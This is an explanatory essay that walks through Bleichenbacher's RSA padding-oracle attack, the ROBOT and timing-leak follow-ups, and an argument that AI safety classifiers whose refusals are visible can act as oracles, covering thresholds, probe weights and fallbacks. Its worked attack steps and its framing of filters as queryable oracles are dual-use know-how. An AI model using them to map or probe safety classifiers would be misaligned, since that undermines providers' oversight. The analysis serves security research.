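# Bleichenbacher's padding-oracle attack as a precedent for information leaks from AI safety filters

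## The two systems and the argument that links them

A padding-oracle attack decrypts a message without the key. The attacker sends altered copies of the message to a system that holds the key, and watches whether that system accepts their format. Daniel Bleichenbacher published the best-known early example in 1998, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*. His attack targeted the software that set up secure web connections. If a server reported when messages were badly formatted, an outsider could use about a million of its reports to read a message meant only for the server.

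Companies that run large language models now put hidden checks between the user and the model. These checks block requests and answers that break the provider's policy, and users can often tell when this happens. The 1998 server also revealed the result of a hidden check, but how closely the two systems resemble each other depends on their details.

### RSA and why senders pad their messages

RSA is a public-key cipher: anyone can encrypt with a key that its owner has published, and only the owner can decrypt. The public key is a pair of whole numbers (n, e). The modulus n is a product of large primes, normally two of them, and e is the public exponent. The owner keeps a private exponent d. A message first has to become a number m between 0 and n − 1, which is no obstacle, because a string of bytes already is a number written in base 256. The sender then computes the ciphertext

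c = m^e mod n

and the owner recovers the message with

m = c^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n.

The second operation undoes the first because the owner chooses exponents e and d whose product leaves remainder 1 when divided by the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, where p and q are the key's two primes. For example, if p = 5 and q = 11, then n is 55 and the least common multiple of 4 and 10 is 20. The owner can choose e = 3 and d = 7, since their product, 21, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. The message 8 encrypts to 17, the remainder when 8^3 = 512 is divided by 55. Decryption recovers 8, the remainder when 17^7 is divided by 55. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can work out d, so the security of RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring a number hundreds of digits long.

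Moriarty, Kaliski and colleagues (2016) warn in *PKCS #1*, a later edition of the RSA standard, that these formulas offer no security unless they are part of a fuller scheme. On their own, they always turn the same message into the same ciphertext. If an eavesdropper suspects that the message is a four-digit PIN, she can encrypt all ten thousand candidates under the public key and look for the match. Short messages can also be recovered directly when e is small. If e is 3, encrypting a 128-bit key starts with cubing it, which gives a number of at most 384 bits. If n has 1024 bits, the cube is smaller than n, so dividing by n and taking the remainder leaves it unchanged, and an ordinary cube root recovers the key.

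So before encrypting, the sender pads the message by putting random filler in front of it, which makes the number large and different every time. PKCS #1 v1.5, the 1993 standard for doing this with RSA, requires at least eight random nonzero bytes. Eight such bytes allow 255^8 combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and the eavesdropper would have to try all of them for each PIN on her list. Moriarty and colleagues recommend fresh filler for every encryption, especially when the same data is sent more than once.

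The recipient needs to know where the padding ends and the message begins, so a padded message has marker bytes in set places. After decrypting the message, the recipient's software looks for those markers. If they are missing, the software has no usable message to pass on, so a programmer would naturally have it return an error, and Bleichenbacher's attack relies on that error.

### How a browser sent its secret

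RSA is slow and can encrypt only short messages, at most 117 bytes with this padding and a 1024-bit modulus. Protocols therefore typically use RSA to send a key for a faster cipher, which encrypts most of the traffic. SSL, the protocol that first protected web connections, and its successor TLS both worked this way, though TLS also offered other methods.

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) gives the procedure in full. The client (usually a browser) and the server exchange greetings and agree on a set of ciphers. The server sends a certificate containing its public key. The client then generates a 48-byte "premaster secret" (two bytes of version number and 46 random bytes), encrypts it under the server's RSA key and sends it. Both sides derive their session keys from this secret. Finally, each sends a "finished" message that only someone who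 knows the secret can compute. An eavesdropper who has recorded the connection and later decrypts the encrypted premaster secret can derive the session keys and read the rest of the session.

In SSL 3.0, as Bleichenbacher described it, the server decrypted the block and checked its format. If the format was wrong, the server sent an alert and closed the connection; if it was right, the handshake continued. An attacker who sent an invented block could never finish the handshake, because he did not know what the block decrypted to. But he did not need to finish it, because the server's response had already revealed the result of the format check.

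To counter the attack, Dierks and Rescorla say that a server must not send an alert when it finds a badly formatted block. It must instead replace the premaster secret with a random value and continue the handshake. The handshake then fails at the "finished" messages, as it would for a well-formatted block whose contents the sender did not know. An operator may log the true cause of the failure, but Dierks and Rescorla caution that the log or the timing could leak it.

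### What sits around a language model

A chat window or programming interface often connects the user to more than a language model. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. A model refusal is the text it writes to decline, which may include a reason or a suggestion. A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models towards what it calls safe completions, where the aim is to give a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict on the user's intent. A biology question with both good and bad uses may then get a general answer without the detail that would make it dangerous.

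Some providers add a second layer, a safety classifier, which is a separate model or a small component attached to the main one that judges whether a request or an answer breaks the provider's policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by a team at the AI company Anthropic, in which one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the model's answer as it appears. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For instance, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, and the team trained the classifiers on them.

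A classifier computes a number, which the system compares with a threshold. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. In front of it they put a much cheaper device called a linear probe. A language model produces long lists of internal numbers, its activations, at every token, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

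p = σ(W·ψ + b)

ψ denotes the activations, W the weights, b the constant term and σ the squashing function. A running average over tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the filter.

The probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to the larger classifier. The final score is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, taken before the squeezing step. In a month-long trial on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier checks only the topic, such as whether the content concerns biology.

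Engineers choose the threshold, and each choice trades missed attacks against false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a research collection of chatbot conversations. A company can also deliberately favor one kind of error over the other. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) call that model's safeguards conservative and acknowledge that benign technical work sometimes triggers them.

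Users normally see neither the score nor the threshold, and the company also keeps the weights and training examples private. Anthropic's developer document *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal that can name a policy area but has no field for a score. Sharma and colleagues say they left some details out of their paper for security. Much of the rest is public, including the general architecture and the figures 0.55 and 0.45. RSA is similar in that its method is public and only d is secret.

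A classifier refusal occurs when a classifier stops a response. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, it carries a machine-readable marker, while a model refusal arrives as ordinary text. This difference matters for any comparison with a web server because a classifier refusal means that a score crossed a specific threshold, whereas no engineer set a threshold for a model refusal. Sometimes the system passes the declined request to another model, which answers instead. This is called a fallback, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5.

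### Oracles

In cryptography, an oracle is a system whose responses to an outsider's chosen inputs reveal information the outsider cannot see directly. A system can be an oracle without being designed as one, and the information need not come in a message. Bleichenbacher pointed out that a server's response time could reveal the result of a format check, just as an error message does. An unintended signal such as response time is called a side channel.

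A decryption oracle returns the whole decrypted message for any ciphertext, while a padding oracle reveals only whether the decrypted message has the required filler format. *Chosen ciphertext attacks*, part of the vendor documentation for AQtive Guard, notes that the padding oracle is strictly weaker. Before 1998, many people took some comfort from this distinction. Attacks that needed a decryption oracle looked theoretical, since it was hard to imagine an operator who would decrypt messages for strangers. But theorists had already shown that a device predicting only the last bit of each decrypted RSA message would be enough to recover any message in full. Bleichenbacher found a one-bit oracle that real servers offered to anyone who connected, and a method efficient enough to exploit it. His queries were adaptive, meaning that he chose each one based on the earlier answers.

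An AI system that visibly blocks some requests also fits the definition of an oracle. The request is the question, and the block or its absence is the answer, which reveals which side of the threshold the hidden score fell on. But fitting the definition does little to show that a leak matters, since a lift that buzzes and stays put when overloaded is also an oracle about its own weight limit, and that leak is harmless.

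### The argument in four premises

Whether an oracle does damage depends on further facts. Put as an argument, the comparison between the TLS server and the AI filter needs four of them:

1. An outsider can see the outcome of a hidden check.
2. That outcome depends on something worth hiding.
3. Answers to related questions add up.
4. An outsider can ask enough questions.

The proposed conclusion is that AI providers should do as the TLS designers did and make failures look alike.

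The first premise concerns what an outsider can observe. For the server, this was an alert. For an AI filter, it could be anything a user might notice, such as an error field or a change of model, and the user must also be able to distinguish a block by the classifier from the model's own refusal. The second premise concerns the secret that could leak. The server's format check ran on a decrypted message that contained the key to someone's session. For a filter, the secrets could include the threshold and the contents of the training set, and anyone making the argument has to explain what harm would follow if an outsider learned them.

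The technical argument depends most on the third premise. RSA is malleable, meaning an attacker can alter a ciphertext so that the hidden message changes in a known way. Every answer therefore gives information about the same unknown number. Without this link, even a million answers would not decrypt the message. The corresponding question for a filter is whether the scores of two similar requests are related in a way that an outsider can rely on.

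The fourth is how many queries an attacker needs and how many they can make. Bleichenbacher estimated that his attack needs roughly 2^20 queries, a little over a million, for a 1024-bit key. An AI provider can charge for queries, limit their rate or close the account that sends them, and the number an attacker would need depends on what they want.

If any of the four premises is false, the argument for copying TLS fails, though a provider might still have other reasons to reveal less. Even if all four are true, the argument also requires that hiding the signal harms honest users less than the leak does. Each premise is tested separately below, starting with the 1998 attack, where all four held.

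## How one bit per question decrypts a message

Suppose an attacker has recorded someone else's handshake with a web server. He has the encrypted premaster secret, a number c, and the server's public key (n, e). He can open new connections to the same server, send any number in place of an encrypted secret, and see whether the server accepts the format of the decrypted result. Bleichenbacher showed how to recover the premaster secret from these responses, using little more than multiplication and the details of the padding format.

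### What the server checks

A padded block is exactly as long as the modulus. Call this length k bytes, so that k is 128 for a 1024-bit key. With bytes written in hexadecimal, PKCS #1 v1.5 lays the block out like this:

00 02 (padding string) 00 (data)

The padding string is at least eight random nonzero bytes, so the first zero byte after it separates the padding from the data. The 02 identifies a block meant for encryption; signatures use other values. According to the notes in PKCS #1 v1.5, the opening zero byte keeps the block, read as a number, smaller than n. In an SSL 3.0 handshake with a 1024-bit key, the data is the 48-byte premaster secret, which leaves 77 bytes for padding.

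Bleichenbacher calls a decrypted block conforming if it meets four conditions:

1. The first byte is 00.
2. The second byte is 02.
3. Bytes 3 to 10 are all nonzero.
4. At least one of the remaining bytes is 00.

A ciphertext is conforming if it decrypts to a conforming block. The conditions allow data of any content and any length that fits, so a random block will occasionally meet them.

The standard's notes mention this possibility and treat it as harmless. They put the probability that a random block looks like an encryption block below 2^-16, or one in 65,536, so the format also serves as a rough check for corruption in transit. That error rate is acceptable for accidental errors, but an attacker who can send a million blocks can expect several to pass the check.

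### Multiplying a message without reading it

Random blocks that pass would be no use to the attacker if they had nothing to do with the message he wants. He can make related ones because RSA is malleable. If he picks a number s, raises it to the public exponent and multiplies the ciphertext by the result, he gets

c × s^e mod n = m^e × s^e mod n = (ms)^e mod n

which is a valid encryption of ms mod n. As Boyle (2019), in *20 years of Bleichenbacher attacks*, points out, the attacker needs to know neither m nor the private exponent d to do this.

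The small key from the previous section had n = 55 and e = 3, and the message 8 encrypted to 17. To double the hidden message, an attacker multiplies 17 by 2^3 and gets 136, which leaves 26 when divided by 55. The key's owner decrypts 26 and finds 16.

Bleichenbacher cites a 1982 report by George Davida for the simplest way to exploit this property, which works if the key's owner is willing to decrypt messages for strangers. The owner might recognize the ciphertext 17 and refuse to decrypt it. But 26 looks like a different message, so he decrypts it and returns 16, which the attacker halves to get the original message, 8.

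The attacker in 1998 could choose any s and learn only whether ms mod n was conforming. The web server did not return the decrypted message, so he could not divide it by s to recover m.

### What one acceptance reveals

A conforming block starts with 00 02, and this pins down its size as a number. The same is true in decimal: a four-digit number that starts with 02 lies between 0200 and 0299, whatever its last two digits are. For a block of k bytes, let

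B = 2^(8(k−2))

which is what a 1 in the second byte is worth, as 100 is what a 1 in the second of four decimal digits is worth. If the server accepts the altered ciphertext, then

2B ≤ ms mod n < 3B

The attacker wants to know about m, not about the remainder. Taking the remainder means subtracting n some whole number of times, say r times, so the inequality becomes 2B ≤ ms − rn < 3B. Solving for m gives

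(2B + rn)/s ≤ m < (3B + rn)/s

The attacker doesn't know r, but he can list the candidates. Each value of r gives a narrow band of possible messages, B/s wide, and the bands are n/s apart. Because the recorded ciphertext came from an honest browser, m is a conforming block and lies between 2B and 3B. Only bands that overlap this range can contain m, and when s is small there are few of them. He keeps only the overlaps.

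The attacker learns much less from a rejection. The block may have started with something other than 00 02, or it may have started correctly but had a stray zero byte in its padding, and he cannot tell which. The algorithm uses a rejection only to move on to the next s.

### An example with small numbers

In this example, n = 3337, the product of 47 and 71, the public exponent is 79, and B is 100. The format is simplified to one rule: a number conforms if it is from 200 to 299. The hidden message is 234. The attacker sees only its ciphertext, 610, and knows that the message conforms.

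He starts with s = 12 and counts up, because multipliers from 2 to 11 cannot work. Twice the message is at least 400, which is already too big, and the product cannot come back into range until it has passed 3337 and wrapped around. Since m is below 300, that takes a multiplier above 3337/300, which is about 11.1. The table shows some of his questions. He sees the first and last columns, but only someone who knows the message could work out the middle two.

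| s | 234 × s | Remainder after dividing by 3337 | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,808 | 2,808 | no |
| 15 | 3,510 | 173 | no |
| 29 | 6,786 | 112 | no |
| 43 | 10,062 | 51 | no |
| 44 | 10,296 | 285 | yes |
| 101 | 23,634 | 275 | yes |

For s = 44, he multiplies 610 by 44^79, divides by 3337 and sends the remainder, 2273. The server decrypts this to 285 and accepts it. This is his 33rd question and his first success.

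Now he works out what the success means. The bands for s = 44 are about 2.3 wide and about 76 apart. With r = 2 the band runs from about 156.2 to 158.5, which is below 200, and with r = 4 it starts above 307. Only r = 3 is left, and it gives

(200 + 3 × 3337)/44 ≤ m < (300 + 3 × 3337)/44

or roughly 232.07 ≤ m < 234.34. The only whole numbers in that band are 233 and 234, so one acceptance has cut a hundred candidates to two.

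He now knows enough to choose his next multiplier instead of trying 45, 46 and so on. He wants one that sends one of the two remaining candidates into the accepted range, and that is roughly twice as large as the last so that the new bands are half as wide. The rule in Bleichenbacher's paper requires r to be at least 6.05, so he tries r = 7. The multiplier must then lie between 100.7 and 101.5, which leaves only 101. If m is 233, the remainder for s = 101 is 174, and the server will reject it. If m is 234, the remainder is 275, and the server will accept it. The server accepts, so the message is 234, which he has found after 34 questions.

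The method begins with small multipliers and lets them grow. Large multipliers give narrow bands but more of them, and the attacker can't tell which band is the right one until he has narrowed the range by other means. If he had begun with s = 101, an acceptance would have left 201, 234 and 267 as candidates, spread across the range.

### The same steps at full size

The full algorithm starts with a step called blinding, which the example skipped. It is needed when the hidden number is not already conforming. The attacker tries random multipliers s0 until the server accepts c × s0^e, then attacks that ciphertext instead. Suppose the hidden number in the example were 39, which is outside the accepted range. If the attacker tried s0 = 6, the product would be 234, which he could recover as before and divide by 6 to get 39. With a recorded premaster secret, he can skip this step and set s0 to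 1, because the browser has already padded the secret correctly.

The attacker next searches for the first multiplier, s1, counting up from n/(3B). For a 1024-bit key, the count starts in the tens of thousands. He has no information to guide his choice, so nearly all of his questions here fail. If he has more than one interval left when he succeeds, he keeps counting until a second success and keeps only the parts of the old intervals that overlap with the new bands. Bleichenbacher expected one such extra search to be enough, and later tests support this. Bardou, Focardi and colleagues (2012) found in *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* that about 90% of their runs needed at most one, and 32% needed none.

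With a single interval left, running from a to b, the attacker can aim as in the example. He chooses r first, such that

r ≥ 2(b × s − 2B)/n

where s is the last successful multiplier, and then looks for a new multiplier between (2B + rn)/b and (3B + rn)/a. That range is narrow, often less than 1 wide, and Bleichenbacher expected about every third value of r to give a whole number to try. The factor of 2 makes the new multiplier about twice the old one, so each success roughly halves the interval.

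The attacker's odds improve greatly as he learns more about m. At first, the remainder of ms could be almost any number below n, and the target covers only about 1/65,536 of that range. Once he knows m to within a narrow interval, he can predict the remainder to within about the width of the target, so he can choose an s that hits it roughly half the time. Some of these hits still fail the other format conditions.

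As the interval narrows, the attacker learns the message from left to right, because numbers that lie close together share their leading digits. The first bytes he learns, after the 00 02 he already knew, are random padding, which is useless to him. The premaster secret is at the end of the block, so he learns most of it only in the last few hundred halvings. Once few enough candidates remain, he can stop querying the server and try them all on his own computer.

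Bleichenbacher proved that narrowing the intervals never excludes the message. The message lies in one of the starting intervals, and each acceptance guarantees that it also lies in one of the new bands, so it must lie in one of the overlaps, which the attacker keeps. He did not prove how many questions the attack needs, and instead assumed that successive multipliers succeed independently of each other. He noted that this is not always true. For example, if m and sm both conform and have padding of similar length, then (2s − 1)m often conforms too. He thought that such relations usually help the attacker but could occasionally make the attack much longer.

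### Where the million comes from

The estimate needs two probabilities. The first, Pr(A), is the chance that a random number below n starts with 00 02. It equals B/n, which is close to 2^-16 for keys of the usual sizes. The second, Pr(P|A), is the chance that such a block also meets the other two conditions:

Pr(P|A) = (255/256)^8 × (1 − (255/256)^(k−10))

The first factor is the chance that eight random bytes are all nonzero, about 97%. The second is the chance that at least one of the remaining k − 10 bytes is zero. Multiplying Pr(A) by Pr(P|A) gives Pr(P), the chance that a random block conforms.

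Bleichenbacher put Pr(P|A) at 0.18 or more, which makes Pr(P) about 0.18 × 2^-16, or one in 364,000. He then estimated the total number of questions as

3/Pr(P) + 16k/Pr(P|A)

The 3 is the number of blind searches, one for the blinding and one for each of the first two successes. Each search takes 1/Pr(P) questions on average. The other term is the number of questions needed for the halving. A block has 8k bits, and each success determines about one bit and takes about 2/Pr(P|A) questions. For k = 128, the sum is about 1.1 million, which Bleichenbacher rounded to 2^20.

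The figure is too high for a 1024-bit key, because 0.18 is the value for a 512-bit key. A longer block has more places for the required zero byte, so it passes more often. Bardou and colleagues calculated 0.358 for 1024 bits, and with that value the formula gives about 555,000 questions, or 372,000 if the attacker can skip the blinding. When they ran the original algorithm on 1024-bit keys without blinding, it needed 215,982 questions on average, with a median of 163,183. The mean is higher than the median because some runs are very long. The team attributes the difference between the measured average and the formula's result to the formula approximating an upper bound. Their faster version cut the mean to 49,001.

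The attack came to be called "the million message attack", but it usually takes well under a million messages. In Bleichenbacher's own tests with various 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million, and he warned that the number depends heavily on how the server is built.

The questions are spread very unevenly over the attack. With 0.358 in the formula, the halving phase takes about 5,700 questions, or 1.5% of the estimate without blinding, but determines all but about twenty of the roughly one thousand unknown bits. In *Understanding Bleichenbacher’s CRYPTO'98 Padding Oracle Attack on RSA Encryption*, a programmer's guide to implementing the attack, Dowad says the first success alone takes around 50% to 99% of the questions.

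A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. During the blind search, the attacker can be almost certain that the next answer will be no, so he learns almost nothing from it. Once he can aim his questions, he needs between five and six per bit. That is not far from the limit of one question per bit, since no method could separate 2^1000 candidates with fewer than a thousand yes-or-no answers.

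### From the test oracle to real servers

Bleichenbacher ran his experiments against an oracle he had programmed himself rather than a web server. On June 26, 1998, Bleichenbacher, Kaliski and Staddon acknowledged in *Recent Results on PKCS #1*, a bulletin from the company behind the standard, that nobody had yet carried out the attack on an actual system. The evidence that it would work on one came from observing how servers behaved.

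The programmer Hal Finney examined three SSL servers and reported his findings to Bleichenbacher. One server checked only the PKCS format. Another also checked the message's length and the version number inside it, but it sent different alerts for different failures, so an attacker could still identify the blocks that had passed the format check. The third made all of these checks, and its alerts did not reveal which one had failed. Three servers are too few to estimate how common the problem was, and Finney's examination, as reported, covered alerts but not response times. His findings do show that real products had the leak, and that stricter checking did not remove it if the server also reported which check had failed.

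The implementations differed partly because the SSL documentation did not clearly specify which errors should produce which alerts. One program that Bleichenbacher examined checked the version number only in a compatibility mode. The number was meant to stop attackers from forcing a connection down to the older SSL 2.0, and the programmers had no obvious reason to check it outside that mode.

Web servers were also easier targets than email users. Bleichenbacher and colleagues noted that someone who receives encrypted email is unlikely to process a million messages from a stranger or to report consistently which ones failed to decrypt. A web server routinely does both, and SSL often did not require clients to identify themselves, so the attacker could stay anonymous. At ten connections a second, 2^20 questions would take about 29 hours.

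It was still unclear whether that made the attack a practical danger. The bulletin called the number of messages a deterrent. But on the same date CERT/CC (1998), an American center that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned in an advisory that a sophisticated intruder might be able to recover information from SSL sessions, and it recommended that sites install patches immediately. Both positions seem reasonable given what was known then. The mathematics worked and some servers leaked the necessary bit, but a million connections to a single server was a lot of traffic in 1998.

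### What the attacker gets

With enough questions, the attacker can compute c^d mod n for any number c he chooses. If c is the encrypted premaster secret from a recorded session, he can read that session, even if it ended long before his first question, as long as the server still uses the same key.

The attacker can also forge signatures. To sign a message with RSA, the key's owner turns it into a number and raises that number to the power d, which is the same operation as decryption. The attacker can therefore submit the number he wants signed as if it were a ciphertext. That number will almost never be conforming, so he needs the blinding step, and forgery takes more questions than decrypting a recorded secret.

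The attacker recovers the plaintext of one message, not the private key d. Every answer concerns the number he is attacking, and the intervals close in on that number alone. Manger, who later published a related attack on a different RSA padding scheme, also describes his result as recovering the plaintext and not the private key. An attacker with a padding oracle must repeat the attack for every message, and he can do so only until the server stops answering or its owner changes the key. If he had d, he could decrypt every recorded session on his own computer for as long as he liked.

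### Malleability and a tolerant format

The attack needs malleability, which ties every answer to the same unknown number, and a format that is fixed yet easy to satisfy. Bleichenbacher could in theory have relied on the earlier single-bit results, but he wanted to ask as few questions as possible. He therefore used the two constant bytes at the start of the block, which confine each accepted number to a known range. The number of questions needed depends on how many other checks a block must pass, as these figures for a 1024-bit key show.

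| What a block needs in order to pass | Questions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 00 02 at the start | 38,625 | mean measured by Bardou and colleagues |
| All four conditions | 215,982 | mean measured by Bardou and colleagues |
| All four, and data of the right length | about 20 million | estimate by Bleichenbacher and colleagues |
| The same, and the right version number | possibly over 2^40, about a trillion | estimate by Bleichenbacher and colleagues |

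The last two rows assume a server that reacts identically to every kind of failure, which Finney's second server did not do. The length of the key can also make the check easier to pass. If n had 1017 bits instead of 1024, it would use only one bit of its first byte, and random numbers below n would start with 00 or 01. The attacker would then depend on chance for little more than the second byte, and Bleichenbacher estimated that about 2^13 questions (roughly 8,000) would be enough.

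The algorithm also relies on the attacker knowing for certain what the fixed bytes are whenever the server accepts a block, so he never has to allow for a wrong answer. In the small example, a single false acceptance at s = 43 would have left 238 and 239 as the only candidates. This would have ruled out the real message, 234, and no later question could have restored it.

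## When two failures can be told apart

In Bleichenbacher's attack, the handshake fails whether or not the altered block is conforming, and the attacker only needs to tell the two failures apart. TLS 1.0, published in January 1999, therefore included a rule that servers should treat badly formatted blocks "in a manner indistinguishable from correctly formatted RSA blocks". *Revisiting SSL/TLS Implementations* (Meyer, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2015) traces this rule through the later versions. Programmers tried for more than twenty years to follow it, but researchers kept finding servers that did not.

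### What makes two outcomes distinguishable

Two hidden outcomes are distinguishable if anything an outsider can observe has a different distribution under each. If X stands for the observation, the condition is

P(X | conforming) ≠ P(X | not conforming)

A distribution here means how often each possible observation occurs. If a server always sends alert 20 for one outcome and alert 47 for the other, the two distributions do not overlap, and a single observation is enough to tell the outcomes apart. Distributions of response times do overlap. If one outcome takes a server 30 nanoseconds longer on average, and ordinary variation is ten times that, one measurement is almost useless for telling the outcomes apart, but the averages of enough measurements still differ.

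How many are enough depends on the size of the difference, δ, and the typical scatter of the measurements, σ. The error in an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to σ/√N, so N has to be some multiple of

(σ/δ)²

Halving a timing leak means an attacker needs four times as many measurements. That may stop the attack in practice, but the outcomes can still be told apart.

The attacker can also study both distributions in advance, because the encryption key is public. He encrypts one well-formatted block and one badly formatted block of his own, sends each many times and compares the server's reactions. Since he knows which block is which, he can find a difference without understanding its cause, and the server's owner can run the same test.

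### Five messages to a million websites

Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher’s Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, ran it on a list of the million most popular web domains. Their scanner downloaded each server's certificate and used the public key in it to encrypt five blocks:

1. a correct block, with a premaster secret of the right length and the right version number
2. a block that starts with the wrong two bytes
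3. a block that starts with 00 02 but has its zero byte in the wrong place, so that the secret has the wrong length
4. a block that starts with 00 02 and has no zero byte after that
5. a block that is correct except for the version number

The scanner sent each of the five blocks in a handshake with an invented "finished" message, so all five should have failed in the same way. Boeck and Young (2018) state the test in the slides for their talk, *Return Of Bleichenbachers Oracle Threat*: "If replies differ we have an oracle." If the replies matched, the scanner tried again with a shortened handshake that ended after the encrypted block. It retested every suspected oracle before reporting it, since an unreliable network can also cause a timeout.

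The servers gave themselves away in ways that a test of alert codes alone would have missed. These are some of the pairs of reactions that Böck and colleagues recorded:

| Product | Reaction to a valid block | Reaction to an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco ACE | alert 20 | alert 47 |
| F5, some configurations | alert 40, once | alert 40, twice |
| F5, other configurations | silence until the connection times out | alert 40 |
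| Radware Alteon | alert 51 | connection reset |
| Citrix NetScaler | connection reset | silence until the connection times out |

Only the Cisco device leaked through the alert code, the kind of error message that Bleichenbacher had described in 1998. In the second row, the code is the same and only the number of alerts differs. The difference in the third row appears only in the shortened handshake. An F5 device waited for the client's next message after decrypting a valid block, but closed the connection at once after finding an error. The Citrix result also depended on which cipher the client had asked for. With a different family of ciphers, a valid block produced alert 51 instead of a reset.

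Böck and colleagues found that 27 of the 100 most popular domains were vulnerable, compared with 27,965 (2.8%) of the million most popular. They describe these numbers as rough because they were still improving the scanner while some sites were already installing fixes. They attribute the low overall share to OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, which had implemented the countermeasure correctly. Large sites did worse because many put F5 equipment in front of their servers, and F5's products accounted for about 21,000 of the vulnerable hosts.

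The study traced the flaw to nine vendors and open-source projects: F5, Citrix, Radware, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, IBM, Erlang, WolfSSL and Bouncy Castle. Most of them released fixes. Cisco did not fix its ACE device, which it had stopped supporting in 2013, and owners could not switch off RSA key exchange because the device offered no alternative. Cisco's own website behaved exactly like a vulnerable ACE.

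The first vulnerable site the team found was facebook.com. To prove that the flaw mattered, they used it to sign a message with the private key of Facebook's certificate: "We hacked Facebook with a Bleichenbacher Oracle (JS/HB)." They used the original 1998 algorithm, sending one query at a time. Boeck and Young recall that they tried Amazon's data centers around the world to find one close enough to Facebook's servers, and that they needed several attempts.

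Facebook installed an incomplete repair within a week. When the researchers tried the shortened handshake, the server waited for more messages if the block had decrypted properly but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook fixed that within another week. Its engineers had known which flaw they were repairing and had a working attack to test against, but their first repair removed only the difference in behavior that the first report described. The original bug came from the company's own modification of OpenSSL, and the standard version did not have it.

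Even a correct server was unsafe if it shared a key with a leaky one. The main WhatsApp website passed the test, but several of its subdomains failed, and they held a certificate that was also valid for the main site.

### What a vaguer answer costs the attacker

Some differences help the attacker much more than others. Böck and colleagues call an oracle strong if it lets the attacker recognize blocks that start with 00 02 even when something later is wrong. A weak oracle lets the attacker recognize only blocks that also have the zero byte in exactly the right place.

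With a 1024-bit key, Bardou and colleagues' faster version of the algorithm needed an average of 9,374 questions when the oracle accepted every block starting with 00 02, and 18,040,221 when it accepted only correctly padded blocks with data of one specific length. Böck and colleagues round these figures to 10,000 and 18 million.

The reason is that a weak oracle answers "no" to nearly all the blocks that would have helped. Suppose the data must be 48 bytes long, like a premaster secret. Of the random blocks that start with 00 02, the share that also has 77 nonzero bytes followed by a zero is

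(255/256)^77 × 1/256

or about one in 350. For all the others, the attacker could have narrowed his interval if only he had known how the block started.

At ten connections a second, 18 million questions take three weeks and 10,000 take less than 20 minutes. The argument's fourth premise, that an outsider can ask enough questions, therefore depends partly on which failures the server reports in the same way.

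### Measuring nanoseconds

The ROBOT scan did not measure response times, and Böck and colleagues warned that a server that passed the scan could still leak information through them. Kario, a quality engineer at the software company Red Hat, tested for this but at first could not reproduce the results. *Side-channel leakage verification using statistical approach* (Kario, 2025) describes two causes.

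One cause was that the usual statistical tests assume each measurement is independent of the ones before it. Computer timings are not independent, because a processor caches recently used data, predicts its next steps from previous ones and slows down when it gets hot. The other cause was that the test program took slightly different amounts of time to send different kinds of block, which contaminated the measurements of the server.

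Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, solved the second problem with a double-blind experiment. One program prepares all the encrypted blocks, writes them to a file in random order, and records which is which. A second program, without access to that record, sends the blocks one by one while separate software captures the network traffic and its timing. The analysis matches times to kinds of block only afterwards.

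To address the first problem, Kario compared measurements in pairs. The processor is in nearly the same state when it handles a valid and an invalid block sent moments apart, so slow changes cancel out. The simplest paired test, the sign test, only counts which block in each pair took longer. Suppose the valid block is slower in 600 of 1,000 pairs. If the server treated both blocks alike, this would be as unlikely as getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a chance of less than one in a billion. Kario also used other paired tests and estimated the size of the difference by resampling the data. In later work, the method could detect differences of less than a nanosecond over an ordinary office network.

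All five libraries in the 2023 paper were vulnerable. Two of them, M2Crypto and pyca/cryptography, let Python programs use OpenSSL. Both turned a padding error into a Python exception, which follows a different code path from a normal result. In M2Crypto, this changed the duration of a 155-microsecond operation by about 0.6 microseconds. Kario exploited that difference on an ordinary laptop and decrypted a message in about nine hours, using 163,000 queries. Against pyca/cryptography, where the difference was 7.5 microseconds, decryption took just under four hours.

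The other three handle TLS connections themselves. In GnuTLS, the timing difference probably came from a call to a logging function used only for debugging. After Kario removed the call, a test of 34 million connections for each kind of block showed no remaining difference. NSS, the library in the Firefox browser, copied data in one case and returned an error in the other, so one case took about 5 microseconds longer.

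OpenSSL had passed the ROBOT scan, but the timing of its arithmetic leaked information. Such libraries disguise a ciphertext by multiplying it by a random number before using the private key, then remove the disguise with another multiplication to get the real decrypted block. OpenSSL stored large numbers without their leading zeros, so it handled a block that began with many zeros slightly faster. This revealed information about the block's first bytes, which Bleichenbacher's attack requires. Earlier reviewers had checked the exponentiation, which was sound, but not the step that removed the disguise.

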